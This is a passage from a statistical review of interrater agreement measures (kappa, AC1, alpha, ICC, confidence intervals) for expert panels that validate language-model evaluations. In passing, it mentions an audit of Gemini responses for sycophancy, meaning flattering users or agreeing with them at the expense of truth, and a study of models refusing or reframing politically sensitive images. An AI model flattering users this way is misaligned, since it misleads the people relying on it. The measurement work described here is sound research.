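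Kappa doesn't equal true reliability even under ideal conditions. If two raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, true reliability is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. But on a balanced set with two categories, kappa, PABAK and AC1 are all 0.36, which is 0.60 squared. In the experiment's balanced two-category sessions, kappa and AC1 both averaged 0.37, while true reliability averaged 0.56.

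The benchmark also favors raw agreement because it isn't rescaled. Chance-corrected coefficients divide by one minus chance agreement, and the benchmark does not. Even a coefficient that used the correct figure for lucky agreement, 0.13 on average, would give (0.685 − 0.13) / 0.87 = 0.64 and count as eight points too high. (The paper states that such a coefficient would be too low, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

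AC1's small average error is partly luck, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. AC1 was too low with two categories (0.47 against a true 0.54) and too high with eight (0.66 against 0.58). It rose with the number of categories even though people hardly used the extra ones.

Still, the experiment confirms with real people that kappa is a poor guide to accuracy when the base rate varies. If 60% of responses meet one rubric criterion and 99% meet another, a researcher comparing the two could easily conclude from kappa that the experts are worse at judging the second. The 31% figure for kappa doesn't apply to comparisons between criteria with similar base rates, because the experiment deliberately mixed criteria with very different ones.

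How far this carries over to expert panels is less clear. Every pair of bars has a right answer, and Zhao and colleagues told the participants nothing about how often each answer would be right, so someone who couldn't see the difference had no reason to prefer one category. A doctor rating a capable chatbot, however, expects most answers to be acceptable and may pass the doubtful ones. Zhao and colleagues recognize that such expectations could matter and propose a follow-up study. They also list the visual task and the use of only two raters per session as limitations. In addition, the 384 sessions are far from 384 independent studies, because their 38,400 pairs were drawn from a pool of only 9,950.

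### Larger panels and longer scales

*How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) extended the question to several raters and numerical scales. It starts with three imaginary teams of three raters estimating seven pilots' years of experience. Team 1 gives 20 ones and a single two, so its members disagree about only one pilot. Team 2 disagrees about all seven, but its estimates vary widely from pilot to pilot. Fleiss' kappa, alpha and Conger's kappa, which extends Cohen's to several raters, all rank Team 2 first and Team 1 last. Fleiss' kappa for Team 1 is −0.05.

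Quarfoot and Levine simulated eight raters scoring 100 items on scales of 4 to 11 points. The first rater's scores came from one of six distributions, some spread across the scale and others concentrated in a small part of it. The other seven raters' scores scattered around the first rater's in one of six patterns, from close agreement to pure chance. Quarfoot and Levine ran each combination 500 times with quadratic weights. They called a coefficient robust if it stayed about the same for a given pattern of scatter, whatever the distribution of scores.

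By this standard, AC2 did far better than Fleiss' kappa on the nine-point scale. For the five patterns with some real agreement, changing the distribution moved Fleiss' kappa by 0.35 to 0.65 and AC2 by 0.05 to 0.13. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, a weighted relative of PABAK, behaved much like AC2. Quarfoot and Levine conclude that the kappas and alpha are difficult to trust.

But alpha's behavior follows from what it measures. For one pattern of fairly close agreement, alpha was 0.94 when the scores lay mostly at the two ends of the scale and 0.43 when they were highly skewed. In that pattern, the scatter around the first rater's score has a variance of about 1, and the first rater's scores have a variance of roughly 11 in the first distribution and 0.7 in the second. The simple ICC formula then gives 11/12 = 0.92 and 0.7/1.7 = 0.41, close to the simulated values. Alpha fell because the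 items became harder to tell apart, which is correct for a measure of reliability. Quarfoot and Levine wanted a measure of how close the scores are, and no other kind of measure can count as robust under their definition.

When ratings were pure chance, the kappas and alpha did better. They were consistently near zero, while the Brennan–Prediger coefficient ranged from −0.09 to 0.09 and AC2 was also less steady. These deviations are small, but the simulation was an easy test for AC2. Its seven random raters chose among all nine scores with equal probability, so their ratings had no tendency to cluster at the top. The simulation did not include a case like the two raters who toss a coin between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale and get an AC2 of 0.94.

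Quarfoot and Levine also used a real panel of eight experts, including mathematicians and teachers, who rated 12 geometry problems on 14 nine-point scales. On the scale for how likely a problem is to give students a positive view of mathematics, the kappas and alpha were between 0.17 and 0.20, but the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and AC2 were above 0.6. For difficulty and novelty, where the ratings covered much more of the scale, all five coefficients were close to one another. The researchers had chosen the problems to cover a wide range of difficulty, without considering the other 13 scales. With only 12 problems, the standard errors were often around 0.2, so the individual values are rough. The gap between the coefficients is more informative because they all use the same ratings.

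Longer scales also tended to raise every coefficient when the scores spread out to fill the scale and the raters' scatter grew more slowly or not at all. It is therefore risky to compare a panel that used a five-point scale with one that used a ten-point scale, even if both studies report the same coefficient.

### The 60% threshold

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, plotted kappa and AC1 against the base rate for two raters with the same accuracy on both categories. They state that the kappa paradox becomes evident once the base rate exceeds 60%, and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

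The 60% threshold is much too low for most purposes. For two raters who are each right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 at a base rate of 50%, 0.80 at 60%, 0.78 at 70% and 0.73 at 80%. Few readers would interpret 0.80 differently from 0.81. Kappa falls steeply only at higher base rates, so a researcher who abandoned it at 60% would gain very little.

Their example from practice also gives kappa more support than they allow. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials.

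| Feature | Reported agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of randomization | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Trial design | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Primary endpoint | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Quality, good or poor | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

AC1 can't be higher than the raw agreement it corrects, so the first three agreement figures must measure something else. They appear to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, which would be 48 of 57 for the unit of randomization. Raw agreement on that feature would be 0.89 if counted over pairs of evaluators.

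Zec and colleagues consider the AC1 of 0.88 plausible and attribute the kappa of 0.04 to the paradox, but kappa is the better warning here. The evaluators labeled a trial as randomized by community only ten times in all, and one evaluator never did. If 48 trials were unanimous, those ten labels fell on nine trials, and only one trial got the label from two evaluators. When one evaluator chose "community", another agreed only 10% of the time. Whether a trial randomized individuals or communities is a matter of fact, so at least one evaluator was wrong each time they disagreed.

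Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators labeled so many trial designs "parallel" partly because they lacked the expertise to recognize less common ones. A reader would notice that problem from a kappa of 0.23 but would probably miss it from an AC1 of 0.78.

### Strict and lenient coefficients

Coefficients can be ranked by how high they tend to be, without defining a true value. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) ranks 23 coefficients this way by comparing their formulas for two raters and two categories. Raw agreement tends to be highest, followed by Perreault and Leigh's index, then AC1 and PABAK, then kappa, alpha and Scott's pi. Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, which takes its chance term from the most common category, tends to be lowest.

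They then calculated eight of the coefficients on 180,000 randomly generated tables, with two, five or nine categories and 10 to 2,000 items. The coefficients mostly ranked in the same order, but with two categories and 2,000 items, kappa averaged higher than AC1. In random tables, a rater who passes 80% of items is paired as often with one who fails 80% as with one who also passes 80%, and Cohen's chance term is low when two raters lean in opposite directions. Experts who rate the same responses rarely differ that much, so the order from the formulas is a better guide for them. When the researchers kept both raters' base rates between 45% and 55%, kappa, AC1, PABAK, alpha and pi no longer differed detectably.

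The order helps readers compare a study that reports AC1 with one that reports alpha, but it doesn't show which coefficient is better. Zhao and colleagues warn reviewers not to mistake a low estimate for rigor, and they suspect that AC1 is gaining popularity partly because its estimates tend to be high.

### Which guesses a coefficient can correct for

In all four designs, raters who are unsure don't lean towards the most common rating. Gwet's raters choose either category with equal probability when unsure, the people who compared bars had no reason to favor either category, Quarfoot and Levine's random raters use the whole scale, and Zec and colleagues' curves assume equal accuracy on both categories. AC1 and AC2 depend on the assumption that unsure raters don't favor the most common rating, and none of these tests could show what happens when they do.

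*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns forensic firearms examiners, considers an observer who judges perfectly on some items and guesses on the rest, choosing each category as often as it occurs. Kappa then equals the share of items on which the observer did not guess. For example, an observer with a raw agreement of 0.88 and a chance agreement of 0.42 has a kappa of 0.79. The paper adds that real judgment is rarely so clear-cut and that guesses don't always follow the categories' true proportions.

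The same algebra applies when two raters guess independently, and kappa then equals the share of items on which neither guesses. The values below assume unlimited data and a true base rate of 95%.

| How the raters guess | Items each rater guesses on | Items with no guess | Gwet's true value | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass half the time | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Pass half the time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
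| Pass 95% of the time | 5% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Pass 95% of the time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

When raters guess by tossing a fair coin, AC1 is close to Gwet's true value and kappa is too low by either standard. When guesses follow the base rate, kappa exactly equals the share of items without a guess, while AC1 is accurate by Gwet's standard only if guesses are rare. AC1 is also nearly the same for raters who toss a coin on 5% of items (0.94) and raters who guess on half of the items and usually guess "pass" (0.92). Kappa is 0.64 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

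Whether a match between unsure raters counts as luck depends on the statistical model. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) divides such matches into chance agreement and a "true" part that comes from the correlation between the raters' decisions. This seems reasonable for two pharmacists who are unsure about an answer but have noticed the same suspicious dose. Their match is partly luck and partly shared knowledge, but Gwet's definition would discard all of it.

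None of these studies observed what experts do when they can't decide whether to pass a response, which is the most important unknown for panels that pass nearly everything. If experts usually pass these responses, the tests that favored AC1 provide little evidence about such panels. Kappa wouldn't necessarily be right either, because experts may pass doubtful responses more or less often than the base rate.

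## What few raters and few items can show

Even a well-chosen coefficient means little if a single rating can change it greatly. If two experts grade the same 40 responses pass or fail, and each fails a different one, kappa is −0.03. Changing one rating, so that one expert fails both of those responses, raises kappa to 0.66.

| | Each fails a different response | One also fails the other's |
|---|---|---|
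| Counts | 38/1/1/0 | 38/1/0/1 |
| Raw agreement | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Negative agreement | 0 | 0.67 |

The two tables differ by one of 80 ratings, but Landis and Koch's label changes from "poor" to "substantial". AC1 barely changes, as with Gwet's 125 cases. All the study's evidence on whether the experts fail the same responses comes from two responses, whichever coefficient it reports.

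### How many bad responses a sample contains

If 5% of a model's responses are bad, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of containing none of them.

| Responses in the sample | Bad responses expected | Chance of none | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 74% |
| 40 | 2 | 13% | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 4% |

If 5% of a model's responses are bad, a researcher needs a sample of 181 to have a 95% chance of including at least five bad ones. The median study of clinical decision support in the healthcare review had 22 outputs. At the same failure rate, about a third of samples of that size would contain no bad responses.

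Complete agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two experts who disagree on 7.2% of all responses have a 5% chance of matching on 40 in a row, so a true disagreement rate of about 7% remains plausible after 40 matches.

A low kappa can also be an accident of sampling. Suppose two experts rating a very large number of responses would both fail 5% of them and disagree on another 5%, for a kappa of 0.64. In 13% of samples of 40, there would be no response that both experts fail, and kappa would be zero, negative or undefined.

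### Three ways to calculate an interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage of samples in which it actually does so is its coverage. Researchers calculate intervals for agreement coefficients in three main ways. An analytic interval uses a formula for the standard error and extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The jackknife leaves out one item at a time, recalculates the coefficient and derives the standard error from how much the results vary. The bootstrap draws many new samples of the same size from the observed items, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting coefficients as the interval.

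All three perform badly on the 40-response example. The bootstrap column below ignores resamples in which kappa is undefined.

| Counts | Kappa | Analytic | Jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38/1/1/0 | −0.03 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.05 | −0.06 to 0 |
| 38/1/0/1 | 0.66 | 0.03 to 1.28 | −0.82 to 2.13 | 0 to 1 |
| 39/0/0/1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | undefined | 1 to 1 |

The intervals in the top row look precise, but they all exclude 0.66, the value that one more fail would have produced. A bootstrap can only reuse items that are already in the sample. No response in the top row has two fails, so no resample contains such a response, and kappa cannot rise above zero. In the bottom row the raters never disagree, so every resample gives a kappa of 1 or an undefined value. If neither rater fails anything, every resample is undefined. The middle row has one shared fail and one split, and its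 intervals at least show that almost nothing can be concluded from the data.

Adding more responses that both raters pass would not help. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* shows that, for two raters and any number of items, some pattern of ratings has a standard error above 0.31. The middle row is such a pattern. Its standard error is 0.32 with 40 responses and would still be 0.31 with 4,000 if both raters passed all the extra ones. The title overstates the problem, though. If bad responses turn up at a steady rate, a larger sample contains more of them and the standard error shrinks. Precision depends mainly on the number of fails, so a researcher can plan a sample size after guessing the failure rate.

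### Which intervals to trust

Some confidence intervals are too narrow even when the ratings are well spread. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet (2020) examined a 1979 formula for the standard error of Fleiss' kappa that the statistics program SPSS and many researchers use. The formula assumes that raters agree only by chance, so it is valid for testing whether kappa is zero but not for measuring precision. In simulations with seven raters and five equally common categories, its 95% intervals covered the true value only 56% to 60% of the time. Intervals from Gwet's own formula covered it 93% of the time with ten items and 95% with 50.

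Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found that bootstrap intervals for Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha had close to 95% coverage and that analytic intervals had much lower coverage. They advised against the analytic interval, and Geijer and colleagues repeat this advice for radiologists. But Zapf and colleagues acknowledge that the analytic formula they tested is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. Their results are a good reason to avoid that formula, but not analytic intervals in general. The results also don't show that the bootstrap is safe for a small panel at the ceiling, because the simulations used at least 50 items and no very rare categories.

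The choice of bootstrap matters too. Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha resamples pairs of ratings instead of whole items and keeps expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues found that its median coverage was only 60% with 100 items, and *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a paper on an R package, reports 74%. Both papers therefore recommend resampling whole items, each with all its ratings, and recalculating everything.

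Even resampling items is not enough when there are few of them, according to Hughes (2022) in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, because resampling a dozen items produces so many duplicates that the new samples vary too little. Hughes instead developed a jackknife on a logarithmic scale. In simulations of numerical ratings, its confidence intervals contained the true alpha close to 95% of the time, even with four items and 16 raters. He could not check this in the same way for unordered categories, because alpha then has no precisely defined true value.

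Hughes tried both methods on a data set of Krippendorff's in which four coders sorted 12 items into five categories. Alpha was 0.743, with a bootstrap interval of 0.459 to 1.000. The jackknife version, which uses a slightly different estimate of alpha, gave 0.228 to 0.951. Leaving out one item, on which all four coders had chosen different categories, raised alpha to 0.857. The jackknife interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" agreement, which is disappointing but seems to reflect accurately what 12 items can establish.

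Raw agreement is easier to handle because, with two raters, each item either matches or does not, so a researcher can use any good interval for a proportion. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such intervals on simulated test results for language models. Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap were too narrow in small samples, and the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width when all the results are the same. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 38 matches in 40 items, the normal approximation gives 0.88 to 1.02 and Wilson gives 0.83 to 0.99. For 40 matches in 40, Wilson gives 0.91 to 1.

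In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) likewise warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. His software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15. That limit is partly a judgment call, and 16 items are hardly better than 14, but it would prevent some of the worst cases.

### Criteria from the same response

So far each item has been a separate response. With a rubric, though, 40 items may be five criteria applied to only eight responses. If one expert misreads a response, the two experts may disagree on several of its criteria at once. A bootstrap that resamples the 40 items separately assumes those disagreements are independent, so its interval will be too narrow. It should resample whole responses, keeping each one's criteria and ratings together.

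Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgments in each cluster and r is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster. If each response is judged on five criteria and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 40 judgments carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

The effect can be much larger. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models to 350 prompts for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth). The correlation between scores for the same prompt was only 0.171, but each prompt appeared about 25 times, so the design effect was 5.15. The responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and Keough acknowledges that the published intervals should have been about 2.3 times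 as wide.

Drawing whole responses does not solve the problem of a very small sample, such as one of eight responses. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clusters also gave poor coverage in small samples.

### Uncertainty about the raters

All these intervals treat the items as a sample and the panel as fixed, so they estimate how well the same experts would agree on other responses. But readers usually want to know whether other experts would agree.

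Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, shows how much kappa can depend on the choice of raters. Nine psychologists sorted 40 images into the five stages of a scale of physical development, and their kappa was 0.62. Leaving out one psychologist raised it to 0.69, and leaving out another lowered it to 0.60. Leaving out two at a time gave values from 0.59 to 0.72.

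To account for the choice of raters, Gwet adds a second term to the variance. It measures how much each rater's agreement with the panel differs from the average, and it shrinks as the panel grows. For the psychologists, the standard error was 0.045 from the choice of images and 0.055 from the choice of raters. The interval for kappa was 0.53 to 0.71 with the panel fixed and 0.48 to 0.77 with both sources of error included. Only the fixed-panel interval would justify a claim that kappa was above 0.50.

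This method needs enough raters to show how raters differ. Gwet's simulations started at five. With two raters who fail the same number of responses, as in the 38/1/1/0 table, the second term is exactly zero. Two raters form only one pair, so the data contain no information on how much agreement varies between pairs, and the zero doesn't mean that a third expert would agree equally well.

Resampling the raters fails for a similar reason, and no formula can make up for having too few experts. If a bootstrap draws two raters with replacement from a panel of two, half of the resamples pair an expert with herself, which guarantees perfect agreement.

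Resampling does work with a large pool of raters, and it shows the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They tested whether human ratings could distinguish a simulated model from a deliberately degraded copy. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they used the same raters for every conversation. The second figure is more realistic because a strict rater is strict on every conversation. The study compared models and did not calculate agreement coefficients, but ratings in an agreement study with a fixed panel depend on each other in the same way.

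### One rater or the average of several

Studies that use numerical scores often average them, and the average of several experts is more reliable than one expert's score. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k ratings divides the error variance in the ICC formula by k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where ICC is the reliability of a single rating.

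*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers, and three of four trained raters scored each of 60 interpretations.

| Criterion | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive accuracy | 0.545 | 0.782 |
| Nuance preservation | 0.492 | 0.744 |
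| Interpretive coherence | 0.492 | 0.744 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the left using the formula. For nuance, 3 × 0.492 / (1 + 2 × 0.492) is 0.744. The increase is not further evidence that the raters agreed, and with ten raters of the same quality the result would have been 0.91. Han and colleagues published both figures, and the higher one is relevant to their results because they analyzed the averages. But a reader who takes 0.744 as the reliability of a single trained rater will greatly overestimate it. If a study reports "the ICC" without saying which one, readers can't tell whether it applies to a single rater or to the average of several.

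The reliability of the averages is probably also a little lower than 0.744. Han and colleagues used the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores differences in how strict raters are. That is harmless only when the same people rate everything, because a strict rater then lowers every average equally. Here each rater scored 45 of the 60 interpretations, so a strict rater lowered the averages for those 45 but not for the other 15.

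### Nine sycophantic responses

Keough's audit compared a Gemini judge's verdicts with those of a human panel. The panel's consensus was that nine of 73 responses were sycophantic. The judge flagged six of those nine and no others, so it matched the consensus on 96% of responses. Kappa was 0.78, with a bootstrap interval of 0.42 to 1.00.

The interval is so wide because nearly all the information comes from nine sycophantic responses. If the judge had caught one more of them, kappa would have been 0.86, and if it had missed one more, 0.69. The upper limit is 1.00 because almost 5% of resamples contain none of the three responses the judge missed, and kappa is 1.00 in those resamples. A Wilson interval for the share of sycophantic responses that the judge catches runs from 35% to 88%.

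Agreement among the human raters was much lower than 0.78, a figure that could easily be mistaken for it. Five people gave 236 ratings, about three per response. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 on the verdict and only 0.21 on the five-point severity scale. The 0.58 excludes one of the ten pairs, for which kappa was undefined because one rater gave the same verdict on all 18 shared responses. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52. Keough also withdrew an earlier figure of 0.71, which he could not reproduce. It seems to have come from three raters and 18 responses, after he excluded a fourth rater who agreed with nobody.

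These numbers also don't account for the raters' ties to the study. Keough was one of the five raters, and three of the others were members of his family. The raters did not know which model had written each response, but they did know the study's hypotheses. The interval of 0.42 to 1.00 accounts for variation in the choice of responses but not in the choice of raters, so independent raters could produce a kappa outside it. Keough discloses all this and calls the human ratings a consistency check, which seems to be the most they can provide.

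### Two experts and a negative ICC

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked whether a package of research instructions and tools improved AI-written plans for a lung cancer study. Two experts scored 21 plans on seven-point scales without knowing how each had been produced. The 12 plans written with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality, and the nine written without it averaged 5.11. The ICC was −0.15 for a single rating and −0.36 for the average of the two experts' ratings.

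An estimated share of variance can be negative even though the true share can't. The calculation compares how much the plans' average scores differ with how much they would differ from rating error alone, and the estimate of item variance falls below zero when they differ by less than that. The negative value is best read as no sign that the experts agreed on which plans were better. It doesn't show that they had opposite tastes, because with 21 plans the uncertainty runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.3. Averaging can't help when the ratings have no detectable signal in common, and applying Spearman–Brown makes the negative value more negative.

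Yao and colleagues point out that the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 they were trying to detect. This is a useful warning, but the effect could still be real, since errors on individual plans partly cancel out in a group average. Even if the package added 0.39 points and the plans were otherwise equally good, ratings this noisy would give an ICC of only about 0.1. The interval for the difference itself, −0.04 to 0.90, is a better reason for doubt. It is probably too narrow because it comes from a bootstrap of nine and 12 plans, and it doesn't account for how much the result might change with different experts. Yao and colleagues accordingly treat the result as exploratory and call for a larger study.

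## Expert panels with high raw agreement and low kappa

Experts can agree on more than 90% of verdicts and still have a kappa below 0.3. When this happens in studies of language models, researchers tend to attribute the low value to a flaw in kappa and turn to AC1. The published figures are often detailed enough to check whether that explanation is correct.

### Three clinicians and seven kinds of criteria

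*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 conversations in which a simulated user is suicidal, self-harming or otherwise in acute distress. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages and revised a rubric for each conversation. Every criterion belongs to one of seven dimensions, such as recognizing the distress or avoiding moralizing. LLM judges scored the models. To check the judges, three licensed clinicians independently marked criteria as met or not met for four models' replies to 75 of the conversations, which produced 2,908 items with three verdicts each.

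The last column below estimates specific agreement on the rarer verdict, which is "met" for disclaimers and de-escalation and "not met" for the other dimensions. This column is not in the paper.

| Dimension | Share met | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rarer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable resources | 0.64 | 0.895 | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.85 |
| De-escalation | 0.45 | 0.809 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.79 |
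| Compassionate engagement | 0.75 | 0.797 | 0.457 | 0.675 | 0.59 |
| Identification of distress | 0.75 | 0.751 | 0.332 | 0.604 | 0.50 |
| Harmless response | 0.85 | 0.844 | 0.387 | 0.791 | 0.48 |
| Disclaimers | 0.05 | 0.928 | 0.274 | 0.920 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding moralization | 0.90 | 0.859 | 0.206 | 0.828 | 0.28 |
| All criteria | not given | 0.834 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.77 |

Rein and colleagues warn that kappa alone would mislead readers here. Kappa was lowest for moralization and disclaimers, which they describe as the two dimensions on which the clinicians agreed most, although the paper's table shows higher agreement on actionable resources than on moralization. Rein and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to extreme base rates and call AC1 "the more faithful summary" in such cases. They identify the weakest dimension as identification, which has the lowest raw agreement and the lowest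 AC1.

### What the clinicians agreed on

The estimates in the last column need only raw agreement and kappa. For moralization:

1. Observed disagreement is 1 − 0.859 = 0.141.
2. Kappa is one minus observed over expected disagreement, so expected disagreement is 0.141 / (1 − 0.206) = 0.178.
3. Expected disagreement is 2r(1 − r), where r is the share of "not met" verdicts. This gives r = 0.098, which fits the published share met of 0.90.
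4. Specific agreement on "not met" is r + kappa × (1 − r) = 0.098 + 0.206 × 0.902 = 0.28.

When one clinician thought a reply moralized, another agreed only 28% of the time. That is more than the 10% expected if their verdicts were unrelated, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But agreement this low is a poor basis for deciding which replies moralize.

The raw agreement figure also makes the panel look more united than it was. When three raters split, one of the three pairs still agrees, so a raw agreement of 0.859 means that the clinicians split on 21% of the moralization criteria and were unanimous on 79%. Combined with the share of "not met" verdicts, this implies that when anyone objected to moralizing, it was usually only one clinician. Exactly one objected on between 13% and 21% of the criteria, and two or more objected on at most 8%.

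Disclaimers show the same pattern in reverse. The four models hardly ever gave one, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a clinician. When one clinician found a disclaimer, another found it only 31% of the time. Two or more clinicians marked the same criterion as met for at most 5% of the disclaimer items, which is at most about 20 items if disclaimers account for about a seventh of the 2,908.

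Nearly all of this is invisible in AC1. Shuffling each clinician's verdicts among the replies would lower AC1 only from 0.83 to 0.78 for moralization and from 0.92 to 0.89 for disclaimers, but from 0.60 to 0.41 for identification. By this test, the clinicians share far more judgment on identification than on moralization, although AC1 is higher for moralization.

AC1 therefore summarizes agreement better than kappa only when the question is how often a second clinician would give the same verdict, and raw agreement measures this more directly. Kappa better indicates whether the clinicians judged the same replies to be moralizing. It ranks the seven dimensions in almost the same order as specific agreement on the rarer verdict, with only identification and harmless response changing places.

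The paper's focus on identification still makes sense for improving the rubric, because the clinicians disagreed most often there. Rein and colleagues tested two possible causes. Agreement was not lower when the user's distress was implicit (79.3%) than when it was explicit (74.0%), and it was the same whether or not a criterion quoted the user's words. They suspect the clinicians disagreed because the instructions didn't specify whether a reply must name the distress or may just act on it. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not test it.

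The low agreement on moralization matters less because the paper draws few conclusions from differences on that dimension. The median model met 98.2% of the moralization criteria by weight, and the best met 99.2%. It seems safe to conclude that models seldom moralize, but which of them moralizes least is much less certain because the clinicians rarely objected to the same replies.

Disclaimers are more of a concern because they produced the largest gap between models in the study. One model met 84.6% of these criteria by weight, while the median was 8.3%. The clinicians did not rate that model's replies, and none of the four models in their sample gave disclaimers at a similar rate. They might well agree much better on replies that contain a clear disclaimer. The kappa of 0.27 comes from replies that almost never contain one, so it is not evidence for or against the comparison between models.

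### Why the pooled kappa is higher than the average

The clinicians' kappa is 0.640 when all 2,908 items are pooled, but the seven separate kappas average only 0.434. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first is "substantial" and the second "moderate". The pooled kappa is higher because it also counts the clinicians' agreement that replies usually avoid moralizing and usually lack disclaimers, which every rater would notice.

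An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each dimension has the same number of criteria, and the clinicians mark criteria as met at random, at the published rates of 90% for moralization and 5% for disclaimers.

- Within each dimension, kappa is 0.
- Across all dimensions, raw agreement is 0.68, because clinicians often match on the one-sided dimensions.
- The overall share met is 0.63, which gives a chance agreement of 0.53.
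- Pooled kappa is (0.68 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.32.

Raters with no shared judgment about any individual reply would thus reach a pooled kappa of 0.32.

Rein and colleagues publish both figures and acknowledge that varying base rates inflate the pooled one. They attribute most of the drop to 0.434 to skew rather than confusion among the raters, but the estimates of specific agreement suggest otherwise for the dimensions with extreme base rates. The average is also better suited to comparing models. All the models face the same mixture of criteria, so knowing that disclaimer criteria are harder to meet than moralization criteria does not help distinguish them.

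### The withdrawn safety labels

Rein and colleagues also asked the same clinicians to rate individual chatbot turns as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether they would send each one, to find out whether models get worse as a conversation goes on. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for willingness to send, so the researchers withdrew the analysis. They present this as a negative result about whether clinicians can reliably label the safety of single turns.

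The paper gives neither the base rates of these labels nor the raw agreement, so the low kappas have at least two possible explanations. If the clinicians would have sent half of the turns, a kappa of 0.05 means that they agreed on 52.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, and the labeling task failed. If they would have sent 95%, the same kappa means that they agreed on 91% of pairs, and AC1 would be 0.90. The labels would then be near ceiling, with hardly any bad turns to identify.

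Clinicians judged that the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for other replies. These averages are too close together to recover the base rate. The difference is slight evidence that each clinician's decisions were somewhat consistent with their judgments of the criteria, although we would expect a person's two opinions of the same reply to be related.

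Withdrawing the analysis was right under either explanation, because the analysis depended on knowing which turns were unsafe, and the clinicians did not agree on that. But the broader negative result needs the missing figures to support it. The paper defends its disclaimer criteria by arguing that skew can make kappa look too low, so it should have checked the withdrawn labels for the same problem.

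It also contrasts the safety label's kappa of 0.03 with the 0.64 that the clinicians achieved on the rubric. This exaggerates the difference, because pooling seven dimensions raised the rubric's kappa, while the safety label is a single question. The kappas for single dimensions are a fairer comparison, and they range from 0.21 to 0.77, still well above 0.03.

### Three disagreements in 200 trials

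A handful of ratings can also produce a low kappa. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models that accept images describe politically sensitive photographs, such as the one of a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Two LLM judges labeled 21,708 responses by answering five yes-or-no questions about each. To validate the labels, three human experts answered the same questions about a sample of 200 responses.

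| Question about the response | Share yes | Raw agreement | Mean Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the language of the prompt? | 99.3% | 0.990 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Is it a refusal? | 5.2% | 0.973 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Is it complete and correct? | 30.2% | 0.780 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Does it match the image? | 68.5% | 0.773 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Does it advance the official narrative? | 31.3% | 0.650 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

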